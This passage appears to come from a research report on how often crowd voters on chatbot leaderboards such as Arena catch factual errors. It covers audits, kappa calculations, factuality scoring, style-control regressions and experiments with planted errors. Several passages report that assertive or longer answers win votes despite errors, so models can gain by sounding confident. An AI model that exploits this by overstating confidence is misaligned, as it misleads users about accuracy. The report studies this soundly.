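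So the founders themselves believed that voters miss errors, but they did not report how many of the disagreements involved an error. If missed errors caused a gap of that size, they must be more common than the gap suggests, because a voter who misses an error can still pick the accurate answer for its layout or by luck.

The gap also differs greatly between the two sets of battles. In the battles against Llama, voters agreed with the experts 12 to 17 points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Voters' mistakes may explain that gap. In the battles against GPT-3.5, there was hardly any gap, and voters agreed with Expert 2 more often than Expert 1 did (83.1% versus 79.4%).

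### How much agreement chance would produce

Two people can agree often without responding to the same things. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) contains a clear example from another field. Two annotators judged whether fact-checking notes written for one social media post also applied to another. They agreed on 138 of 186 cases, or 74.2%. But each said "applicable" about three quarters of the time, so they would have agreed on 63% even if their answers had been unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for this, is

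κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance, and 1 when they always agree. Here it was only 0.30. Of the 48 disagreements, 13 came from reading mistakes, such as overlooking a keyword, so even people whose job is to check a text carefully miss parts of it.

Arena's re-labelled battles have the same problem, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of them whoever was judging. In the Llama battles it won 81.2% according to voters and 89.4% according to Expert 1. If their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would agree with probability

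0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 0.75.

They agreed 72.8% of the time, slightly less than expected by chance. The observed figures below come from Chiang and colleagues. The other two columns are new calculations based on their published win rates, and assume that every battle had a winner.

| Who is compared | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama battles: voters and Expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
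| Llama battles: voters and Expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama battles: the two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 battles: voters and Expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 battles: voters and Expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 battles: the two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

Voters clearly recognised that GPT-4-Turbo's answers were usually better, so a kappa near zero does not mean that they clicked at random. Random clicks would have agreed with the expert only half the time, since the names are hidden. But voters may not have noticed when a particular answer was worse than usual.

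If there were 80 Llama battles, voters preferred Llama in 15 of them and Expert 1 in eight or nine, but their agreement rate of 72.8% means that they both preferred it in only about one. By the same arithmetic, voters and Expert 2 both preferred Llama in about four battles, and the two experts both preferred it in about five. These battles are the most informative, because a judge who simply favours the generally better model will get them wrong, but there are far too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

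Ties make the calculation even less certain. The published win rates fit either 80 battles for each pair of models, if a tie counts as half a win (89.4% is 71.5 out of 80), or 160 battles with no half wins. Several of the agreement rates, including 89.8%, fit neither total, so the researchers apparently left some battles out. Chiang and colleagues may have excluded ties, as they did when charting battles in an early post about the site, but they do not explain in their conference paper how they treated them.

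The estimate of chance agreement depends on how the researchers treated ties. If voters called 15% of the Llama battles ties and Expert 1 called 10%, counting a tie as a separate choice lowers chance agreement from 75% to about 64% and raises kappa for voters and Expert 1 to 0.24. With the same tie rates, dropping the ties makes the remaining votes more lopsided and raises chance agreement to about 82%, which is hard to reconcile with the observed agreement of 72.8%. With only 80 battles, that observed figure also has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The audit is therefore compatible with voters having some ability to judge individual answers and with their having almost none.

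*VisionArena* (2024), a study of Arena conversations about images, shows how much ties can change agreement rates. Across 100 battles, voters and experts agreed 72% of the time excluding ties and 56% including them. The experts agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 77% and 59%. They were doctoral students who labelled the battles by preference, so the small gap may just mean that neither group was looking for errors.

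For web search battles, Miroyan and colleagues report 68% agreement between voters and three experts, with ties excluded. They compare this with a chance level of 50%, which is reasonable when no model is the favourite. At that chance level, kappa is 0.36. They point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it, so a voter who disagrees with an outside expert is not always mistaken.

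### What checking changed

The win rates from the founders' audit are easier to interpret than the agreement rates. Both experts chose GPT-4-Turbo more often than voters did, in both sets of battles. Its win rate against Llama was 81% among voters and 88% on average between the two experts. Against GPT-3.5, the figures were 76% and 86%. On Arena's scale, the experts' choices would have added about 94 points to GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Llama and 112 to its lead over GPT-3.5.

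We would expect that if the weaker models made more factual errors and voters missed many of them. Careless clicking would also shrink the lead, but about 18% of votes in the Llama battles and 27% in the others would have to be careless to explain the difference. Huang and colleagues' attention checks on their own arena suggested a rate of only 4% to 7%. Still, the experts may have differed from voters in taste as well as diligence, and these samples are also small. Voters and experts also agreed on which model was better overall. Missed errors are more likely to change the order when two models are closely matched, as they usually are on the site.

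### How many errors the checkers miss

An audit can only find errors that its own checkers notice. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) tested how reliable such checkers are, using chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and infectious diseases in children. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers first read the answers section by section and marked factual errors. GPT-5 then looked for errors too. Finally, other medical professionals and fact-checkers reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of which had caused disagreement among the first readers or between them and GPT-5.

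The first readers often missed errors that later readers found. In about 70% of comparisons with the medical professionals, the first reader had marked no error and the professional found one. The opposite happened in 3%. The first readers had caught about 17% of the errors that the professionals confirmed in these sections, and about 16% when the fact-checkers were the standard.

These readers were looking for errors, and many had medical training, so the figures are discouraging for casual voters. But the people who confirmed the errors may have been too ready to find them, since they saw mostly suspicious sections and read comments describing the suspected mistakes. When two medical professionals judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but nearly always because both said there was an error. After correction for chance, their agreement was close to zero.

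GPT-5 missed errors too. It found nothing wrong in 173 sections where a medical professional saw an error, and flagged 62 where the professional saw none. So an AI checker may be more thorough than a human reader and still miss many errors.

The students who re-labelled Arena's battles had to compare two whole answers in a few minutes, so they probably missed errors too. If a student and a voter missed the same error, they may have chosen the same answer, and the audit would have counted that as agreement.

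### Surge AI's 500 votes

Surge AI judged the voters much more harshly, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 votes it examined. It presents this result under the heading "52% Wrong".

The company gives two examples. In one, a voter asked about a line from *The Wizard of Oz* and chose an answer that wrongly placed it at Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City. The losing answer correctly said that she speaks the line on arriving in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one has an area of 117.

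Both answers won votes despite clear factual errors. They prove that wrong answers can win, but not how often, since Surge presumably chose these examples because they were striking. Surge also says that the cake-pan answer won because it looked more confident, but that is a guess, because voters don't give reasons.

Surge does not describe how it selected the 500 votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers could see which answer had won, or whether they looked anything up. A disagreement could therefore be a proven factual error or only a difference of taste, especially when the answers were poems or travel plans.

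It also matters whether the 500 votes included ties. If they did not, a coin flip would have matched Surge's choices half the time, so voters did slightly worse than chance. That could happen if false answers tend to be more attractive, or if Surge selected votes it found suspicious. If ties were included, a 52% disagreement rate is less remarkable. In *VisionArena*, voters and experts disagreed in 44% of battles when ties counted, and the experts disagreed with each other in 41%.

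*SciArena* (2025) reports a more lenient review of votes in an arena for questions about scientific literature. The researchers who built the arena examined 150 votes and felt able to judge 133. They considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable but acceptable, and 12 (9%) wrong. They asked only whether each vote was defensible, and they had an interest in finding that it was. SciArena's users also probably know more about their subject than Arena's casual voters. Even so, the gap between 9% and 52% suggests that the result depends heavily on what a reviewer counts as a mistake.

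Surge's commercial interest is a reason for caution, but Arena has money at stake too. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

Surge's complaint about quality control is better supported. Academic researchers Zhao and colleagues also say that open platforms usually have few safeguards such as attention checks. Surge overstates the problem by saying there are none. Chiang and colleagues describe a test that compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags patterns that are too unusual. But because the test judges users against the crowd, it can catch someone who votes erratically but not someone who misses the same errors as everyone else.

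### How Arena checks two million claims

On 14 July 2026, Arena added a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). The default ranking still uses votes alone, so visitors have to switch the new one on. Arena says votes may not always reflect accuracy because checking claims by hand is slow and laborious.

Software first picks battles at random, splits each answer into individual claims, and keeps only the checkable ones. For example, it would keep a statement about the default setting of a programming function, but not a detail from a story about a boy who loves UFOs. More than 1.3 million of the claims came from text battles and more than 700,000 from search battles.

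AI agents then search the web for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these estimates using claims whose accuracy it has already checked. If the agents assign a 90% probability to a group of claims but only 80% of them are true, calibration should lower the estimate to about 80%.

Arena judges claims by whether credible sources on the internet support them, according to its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026). This works well for most established facts but less well for myths that respectable websites repeat. Arena describes the checking there as "very pedantic", so few readers would care about some of the errors it finds.

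Next, the software averages the probabilities within each answer. Call the averages t_A and t_B. It turns the difference between them into a result for the battle with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B)/τ))

A result of 1 is a clear win for answer A, 0 is a clear win for B, and 0.5 is a tie. The constant τ sets how quickly a difference in accuracy becomes a clear win. Arena chooses τ so that these results vary as much as human votes do.

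This probably makes the curve quite steep. Of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, 64% picked a winner. If those wins are split evenly and every other vote counts as half a win, the votes have a standard deviation of 0.4. For the factuality results to vary as much, they must typically lie near 0.1 or 0.9, so even modest differences in accuracy count as fairly clear wins.

In this example, τ is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration. Answer A makes five claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. Answer B also makes five, four with the same 95% chance and one with only a 5% chance. The averages are 0.95 and 0.77, and A gets 0.97 of a win. If B instead makes twenty claims, still with one bad one, its average is 0.905 and A gets only 0.71 of a win. A single error therefore lowers the average less in a long answer. The calculation also ignores how serious the error is, so a wrong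 release date for a film counts as much as a wrong dose of a drug.

If neither answer contains a checkable claim, the battle has no effect on the factuality side of the ranking, though the vote still counts. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties when they are mostly true and loses when they are mostly false. A chatbot that refuses to give a drug dose would therefore tie with one that gives the right dose and beat one that gives the wrong dose.

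### Combining accuracy with votes

Arena combines the two kinds of result in what it calls a composite Bradley-Terry model. Instead of fitting the scores to the votes alone, it finds one set that explains both the votes and the factuality results as well as possible, by minimising

L = (1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts + a small penalty.

Each L measures how badly the scores predict one kind of result, and the small penalty keeps the scores from becoming extreme. The ranking depends only on votes when the weight w is 0 and only on factual accuracy when it is 1. The default is 0.25.

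Suppose there are only two models, X and Y. Voters prefer X in 60% of battles, but its average factuality result against Y is 0.4. If we ignore the penalty and treat each L as an average over battles, the composite scores imply a win rate for X of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 55%. X's lead falls from about 70 points to 35, but it still ranks first.

Arena says that a weight of 25% makes it practically impossible for an inaccurate model to rank first, while still reflecting what people prefer. Choosing 25% rather than 15% or 40% is a value judgement about how much helpfulness to give up to avoid an error, and a doctor might judge that differently from a novelist.

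### Why the two signals are complementary

Arena found a weak positive correlation between models' preference and factuality scores, and described the two as largely independent. Most of the models voters liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, while GPT and Grok models rose or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply.

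Preference scores have risen over time for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's flagship models have also become steadily more accurate. The Gemini 2.5 series was still Google's most accurate at the time of the audit, although voters preferred later models. Developers can evidently win more votes without reducing the share of false claims.

Arena argues that votes and fact-checks each measure only part of a model's quality. A model that refuses every question never states a falsehood, but it is useless. On its help page, Arena compares a detailed answer that is 90% true with a very short one that is entirely true, and suggests that people would want the short one only when the stakes are extremely high.

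This is a good argument against ranking models by accuracy alone. It also concedes a weakness in the votes, because a separate measure of accuracy would add much less if voters reliably noticed errors and voted against them. Arena says that people increasingly ask chatbots about subjects they do not know, and that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. It also contrasts the audit with style control, which adjusts for presentation instead of looking for errors directly.

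### Why the correlation is not a detection rate

A correlation across models uses averages over thousands of battles, so it does not show what voters did when only one answer contained an error. Accuracy and votes would be correlated even if nobody noticed any errors, as long as the developers that train accurate models also train them to write well. The correlation could also vanish despite voters noticing every error, if the most accurate models were also the most reluctant to answer.

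The differences in accuracy between models may also be too small to produce a strong correlation. Suppose one model makes an error in 45% of its answers and another in 55%, that these errors are independent, and that the answers are otherwise equally attractive. If every voter notices the errors and picks the error-free answer whenever only one answer has an error, the more accurate model wins 55% of battles and leads by 35 rating points. If only a fifth of voters notice, it wins 51% and leads by 7 points. Models differ much more in the other qualities voters like, and those differences could easily hide either lead.

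A more useful figure would be the share of decisive votes that went to the error-free answer in battles where only one answer contained a factual error. Arena has not published this figure, but the company could probably calculate it from the votes and factuality results it already holds.

Call that share W, and let s again be the share of unnoticed cases in which style favours the faulty answer. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the detection rate:

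d = 1 − (1 − W) / s.

| Votes for the error-free answer (W) | Detection rate if style favours neither side | Detection rate if style favours the faulty answer in 65% of unnoticed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 23% |
| 55% | 10% | 31% |
| 60% | 20% | 38% |
| 70% | 40% | 54% |

Arena would also need to estimate s, perhaps by measuring how length and layout affect votes when both answers are equally accurate. The formula again leaves out voters who notice an error but do not mind it. Mistakes by the checking software would also tend to push W towards 50%, making voters look less observant than they are.

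## What wins votes: length, formatting, citations, confidence and correctness

Researchers can look for patterns across thousands of votes without re-checking each one. They measure how the two answers in each battle differ, for example in length or number of citations, and use a regression to estimate how well each difference predicts the winner. The estimate for each difference is called a coefficient. If voters often catch factual errors, more accurate answers should tend to win even after the regression accounts for other differences.

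### How style control works

Style control is a regression of this kind. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that then ran Arena, added four measurements to the Bradley-Terry model: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. With length alone, the formula is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (ln 10 / 400) × (R_A − R_B) + γz

Here p is the probability that answer A wins, and R is again a model's score. The new term is γz, where z measures how much longer A is than B and γ is a coefficient that the software estimates from the votes. If γ is zero, this is the ordinary Arena formula.

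The software measures the length difference by dividing the gap between the two answers' lengths by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. The software then rescales this value so that one unit of z is one standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers.

LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length. If two models have equal scores and A's answer is one standard deviation longer, A wins with probability

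1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)) ≈ 0.56.

That is worth about 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. If the standard deviation were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the longer answer would be nearly twice as long as the other.

Formatting had much less effect, with coefficients of 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. But when LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then included some of the effect that the full model attributes to length. Coefficients can also include the effect of any other feature left out of a regression, such as accuracy.

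Controlling for all four features dropped GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Arena's ranking has used style control by default since May 2025.

The coefficients vary with the models and voters. In their own arena, Huang and colleagues estimated a length coefficient of 0.17 in the first round, which was too uncertain to rule out zero, and 0.39 in the second. Lists mattered far more than on Arena, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.22 in the two rounds. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round, but a coefficient of 0.17 gives an answer one standard deviation longer only a 54% chance of winning if all else is equal. According to the regression, much of the longer answers' success came from their formatting and the strength of the models that wrote them.

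Voters may sometimes be right to prefer longer answers. Between the two rounds, the AI agents in that study used the votes to retrain their chatbots. One chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and that chatbot made the largest gain of the ten, even with style control. Many of its earlier answers may have been too short. LMSYS similarly notes that step-by-step explanations can make an answer both longer and better. Style control may therefore remove credit that an answer deserved.

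Tone is just as hard to separate from substance. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and tone to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and Arena suggests that people may find neutral answers disengaged. But the coefficients for tone were small after the regression controlled for length and formatting, at 0.029 for very positive answers and −0.026 for neutral ones.

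The regression measures an answer's tone but not its correctness, and the examples given for the tone labels include both right and wrong answers. One "negative" answer quibbles with the wording of a riddle and then gets it wrong, giving Sally seven sisters instead of one. A "very negative" answer correctly tells the user that Egypt has never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge. A vote against the riddle answer could be a vote against its error, but a vote against the Egypt answer would punish a correction.

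### Citations that support nothing

Citations should make errors easier to catch, because a voter can click on the source. Miroyan and colleagues tested whether votes in Arena's search arena depended on the content of the cited pages. They took about 780 conversations, about 100 from each of eight prompt types, and downloaded more than 20,000 web pages.

The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to pair each claim in the answers with the page cited for it, and to label the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. Human experts checked some of these labels. The researchers counted the pairs with each label in each answer and added the three counts to the Bradley-Terry model.

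Between equally strong models, an answer wins about 57% of the time if it is one standard deviation ahead in the number of supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) or irrelevant ones (0.27). Contradicting citations had no statistically significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones and may be swayed by the mere presence of a citation.

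This is fairly strong evidence that casual voters seldom open the sources, but weaker evidence that they miss factual errors, because a claim can be true even if the page cited for it is irrelevant. Among the irrelevant citations, the researchers found some pages that were only loosely related and some claims that went slightly beyond their source. Longer answers also tend to contain more citations of every kind, so a preference for length may explain part of both coefficients.

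The result for contradicting citations is even harder to interpret. If answers seldom contradict their own sources, contradictions would affect few votes even if voters caught every one. A non-significant coefficient may therefore reflect too little data rather than no effect.

### Researchers judging scientific answers

Voters in *SciArena* behaved differently. The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, who had an hour's training before voting. The wider research community joined later. Both models received the same passages from scientific papers, and software removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points from their answers. The AI model o4-mini labelled the citations.

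| Feature of the answer | Miroyan and colleagues | *SciArena* |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, combined with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | See above |

In *SciArena*, bad citations hurt an answer about as much as good ones helped it. Expertise is the obvious explanation, since a researcher may recognise a cited paper and know that it is about something else, but the two arenas differ in too many ways to be sure. *SciArena* also groups irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so its negative coefficient could come mainly from the contradicting ones.

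Some evidence suggests that voters' preference for longer answers depends heavily on the task. In the search arena, the coefficient for length fell from 0.334 overall to 0.156 when people asked for a specific fact. That is close to the figure for *SciArena*, even though the search arena's voters were still casual. People who want one fact have less use for a long answer, whatever their expertise.

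Expertise seems to make less difference to the preference for length. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed a dataset in which experts and non-experts had compared the same 10,000 pairs of answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, the link between being longer and winning was about 0.31 for experts and 0.37 for non-experts. Expertise alone therefore need not remove a preference for long answers, though this analysis does not test whether experts check citations better.

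The instructions voters receive may also affect how they treat citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, point out that studies often leave judges to decide what makes an answer better, and that even experts can judge citations lazily. They recommend clear criteria and tools that show the relevant passage of a source. Arena's casual voters get no criteria, while *SciArena*'s first voters had training. However, no study has given the same voters different instructions to see whether they treat citations differently.

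Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 comparisons of scientific answers by people who had or were studying for PhDs. These judges penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, such as an answer that cited source 7 when the list stopped at 6. An increase of one standard deviation in such mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points. The judges could have spotted a missing entry without opening a source or knowing the subject, and the study did not test whether they noticed claims that the cited sources failed to support.

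The same researchers re-analysed 12,249 *SciArena* votes and found that extra citations slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning, by 3.5 points per standard deviation, whereas *SciArena* had reported a slightly positive coefficient. Judges preferred answers with varied sources and content that the other answer lacked. Once the new analysis controlled for these preferences, length no longer had a significant effect. The judges, who were researchers, may have chosen longer answers because they contained more, not because they looked more thorough. The same could be true of some casual voters.

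### Whether accuracy wins votes

Findeis and colleagues provide the most direct estimate of how accuracy relates to Arena votes. They took 10,000 English conversations from mid-2024 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the two answers on 40 traits, such as which was more verbose or more factually correct. It could also say that a trait applied to both answers or to neither. They then compared these choices with the votes, using a measure called strength:

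strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which Gemini judged that one answer showed more of the trait than the other. κ is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, as in the audits. Chance agreement here is one half, so κ is twice the agreement rate, minus one. A strength of 1 would mean that one answer in every pair showed more of the trait and that this answer always won.

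| The answer that | Relevance | κ | Strength | Share of votes it won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 62% |
| is more verbose | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 58% |
| is more factually correct | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 68% |
| makes more confident statements | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 62% |
| admits more uncertainty or limitations | 0.27 | −0.18 | −0.05 | 41% |

The last column is a new calculation from the published values of κ. Correctness has a lower strength than verbosity only because Gemini labeled answers as differing in correctness less often than in verbosity. When answers differed on these labels, voters chose the more correct one 68% of the time and the more verbose one 58% of the time. Agreeing with the user had a strength of only 0.04.

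So votes seem to carry some information about accuracy. The 68% also measures something similar to the share of decisive votes won by the error-free answer, which Arena has not published. Putting 68% into the earlier formula gives a detection rate of about 35% if style favours neither answer.

That estimate is probably too high. The answers that Gemini rated more correct also tended to be rated better structured, more verbose, more confident and richer in examples, and each of these traits wins votes on its own. If these traits would have given the "correct" answer 60% of the votes from people who noticed no error, the estimated detection rate falls to about 19%, and at 68% it falls to zero.

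The link Gemini found between correctness and length is also odd, since longer answers have more chances to contain an error. Stronger models may write both longer and more accurate answers. Gemini may also have mistaken thoroughness for accuracy. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's biases may exaggerate the link.

A small check, in which two members of the team compared 101 pairs of answers, gives more reason for doubt. When they and Gemini both saw a difference in correctness, they agreed with Gemini on which answer was more correct only 64% of the time, the lowest figure for any of the ten traits they checked. The two people agreed with each other 90% of the time.

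Arena's voters agreed with Gemini slightly more often than people who were specifically judging correctness did. If Gemini were right 64% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to what voters like, even voters who always chose the more correct answer would match its choice only 64% of the time, less often than Arena's voters did. Gemini's label therefore probably reflects a general impression of quality that voters share. However, the check probably included no more than about 30 pairs that differed in correctness, so the true agreement rate could be much higher.

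The measured advantage in correctness also depends on which AI model judges the answers. When Claude Opus 4.7 was compared with GPT-4o, the strength of Opus's advantage in correctness was 0.18 with Gemini as the judge and 0.41 with Claude Haiku 4.5 judging the same answers.

Arena's κ for correctness is 0.35, lower than the 0.51 that Findeis and colleagues found in each of two other datasets with raters whom researchers had recruited. Recruited raters chose the answer Gemini labeled more correct about 76% of the time, compared with 68% for casual voters. Casual voters may be less sensitive to accuracy, but the datasets also contain different questions and answers.

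Voters' preference for confident answers is a concern however often they detect errors. They chose the more confident answer 62% of the time and the one that admitted more uncertainty 41% of the time. Confident answers may win partly because models sound surer when they are right. Findeis and colleagues compared each trait with the votes separately, so their results do not show whether confidence still helps a wrong answer.

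### The same model with and without search

Miroyan and colleagues also ran a test closer to an experiment. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with itself in Arena's ordinary text arena, giving web search to only one side. They hid the citations so that voters could not favour an answer for having them.

Across 544 battles, the version with search won 143 and the version without won 156, a difference that chance could easily produce. But when people asked for a specific fact, they preferred the version with search (p = 0.012). Search makes Gemini models considerably more accurate on a standard test of factual questions, so this suggests that accuracy can win votes even when the answer shows no visible sign of it.

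This evidence is not conclusive, because factual questions were only one of eight types of prompt, and comparing several types makes a chance result at that level more likely. The researchers also suggest that answers written with search won because they gave more precise dates, names and statistics. Voters may like precise details whether or not they are correct.

### What observed votes cannot separate

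Like vote totals, regressions cannot separate voters who miss an error from voters who notice it and do not mind. They also cannot show that a feature causes wins, only that it is associated with them. In *SciArena*, for example, the estimated effect of citation count changed from slightly positive to slightly negative when researchers controlled for other factors. Either result could change again with a better measure of content or accuracy. Adding more controls does not always improve the estimate. If voters value an explanation that makes an answer longer, controlling for length removes some of what they value.

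Researchers can isolate the effect of one feature of an answer by changing it and keeping everything else the same. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Hou and colleagues ran a similar test of citations, though their judges were four AI models instead of people. They altered the reference list of one answer in each pair and kept its text the same. Wrong publication dates or scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose the answer. Attaching the wrong web addresses to the titles reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. This change leaves a list that looks normal but links to the wrong sources.

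## Experiments on whether people catch confident wrong answers

Researchers can directly measure how often people catch wrong answers by asking them to judge answers already known to be wrong. Most such experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. The judges were usually paid workers who had not chosen the questions.

### Assertive wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how confident chatbots sounded. Five models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The models had a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" for some answers, a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain for others, and no instruction about tone for a baseline group.

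Crowdworkers then viewed the answers in pairs and marked any with factual errors or other faults, such as repetition. They had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the actual number of errors.

| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers found an error in | Researchers found an error in | Crowd's figure as a share of the researchers' |
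|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

These figures exclude the model's refusals, and the last column is a new calculation. Crowdworkers marked errors in three times as many cautious answers as assertive ones, although the researchers found errors in only half as many. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and state fewer facts.

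The last column probably understates the share of errors one person would catch. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, Hosking and colleagues collected four verdicts on each answer and kept the majority view, so they didn't count an error that only one person noticed. A single crowdworker would have caught about 55% of the errors in cautious answers, 30% in baseline answers and 18% in assertive answers, assuming that they used the same method here, that all errors were equally easy to spot and that nobody raised a false alarm.

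The researchers checked only a few answers themselves, so the true error rates are uncertain. Their percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The researchers also knew which effect they were looking for. But chance can hardly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

The earlier experiment also included answers to the wrong prompt as an attention check. Crowdworkers rated these lower than the answer beside them more than 97% of the time, so they were reading. But they also marked the off-topic answers as factually wrong more often, even though an off-topic answer can be accurate. Compar:IA's voters similarly called replayed answers "incorrect". People seem to assume that an answer they dislike is also factually wrong. The reverse assumption, that an answer they like is accurate, may explain why they don't suspect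 assertive answers.

Asking crowdworkers to check answers for specific faults also changed their overall opinions. The overall scores they then gave reflected those faults more closely than the scores of people who were asked only how good each answer was. Arena voters, too, are asked only for an overall opinion.

### Planted errors in a side-by-side vote

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) describes the experiment most like an arena vote. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 questions that needed no special expertise, and edited the results by hand where necessary. Some versions were correct. Some contained minor errors, such as invented names and wrong numbers, and some contained major ones, such as false facts and bad advice. Others had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each version came in two lengths, about 50 and 100 words.

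On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 377 crowdworkers compared pairs of these answers and picked the better one or declared a tie. They had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Twenty people with master's degrees, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of the 5,280 pairs and spent about two minutes on each.

The major errors were blatant. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and playing the flute.

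Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo scores, which use the same scale as Arena's ranking. The win rates below were calculated for this report from those scores, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Comparison | Correct answer's win rate with crowdworkers | With experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct against one minor error, both long | 52% | 54% |
| Correct against several minor errors, both long | 58% | 69% |
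| Correct against several major errors, both long | 59% | 83% |
| Correct but short against long with several major errors | 42% | 69% |

Crowdworkers responded in nearly the same way to a wrong number and to dangerous advice. If the answers were otherwise equally attractive, the correct answer's 59% win rate means that only about one in five crowdworkers noticed the major errors and voted against them, compared with about two in three experts. Making the answer with major errors 50 words longer was enough for crowdworkers to prefer it to the correct one.

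In a second round, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which let people who noticed errors but still liked an answer say so. Among short answers, the crowdworkers gave the correct ones 963 points for accuracy and those with several major errors 955. The small gap suggests that they missed the errors, rather than noticing them and not minding.

Wu and Aji's crowdworkers may not have noticed much. In the first round, their scores for all twelve versions, including those in broken English, fell between 921 and 1,091, which suggests that many clicked without reading. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that only 24% of paid crowdworkers passed a deliberately simple attention check, even with a bonus for passing it. The casual voters in Huang and colleagues' arena passed nearly all of theirs. If half of Wu and Aji's crowdworkers had clicked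 at random, the rest would have noticed and voted against major errors about 38% of the time instead of 19%. Pay may attract people who want to finish quickly, whereas casual voters take part by choice.

### When people know the answer is false

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) told participants what was false, so they didn't have to spot the errors themselves. Three hundred Mechanical Turk workers took part in four experiments. Each chose between two ChatGPT responses five times and received $0.50 for about three minutes' work.

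In the first experiment, the two responses had the same words, but one was plain text and the other had true statements bolded and underlined and false ones crossed out in grey. Participants preferred the plain version in 223 of 370 choices, or 60% (the paper's summary gives 61%).

The 60% result is weaker evidence of indifference to truth than it seems. Both versions contained the same false statements, and participants said the plain one looked neater but the marked one made fact-checking easier. A page of underlined and crossed-out text is unpleasant to read. The statistical test also treats each participant's five choices as if they came from five different people. If every participant had made the same choice all five times, chance could explain a 60% result.

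The second experiment added a penalty for wrong answers. After each choice, the other version disappeared and participants had to say whether a particular sentence was true, false or not a factual claim. If they answered wrongly, they had to wait 30 seconds before they could correct it. The preference for plain text fell to 51%, probably because people learned after the first round that the markings would help them avoid the wait. Still, 26% of those who chose the marked version answered wrongly even though the markings showed the correct answer, so some participants were evidently not paying attention.

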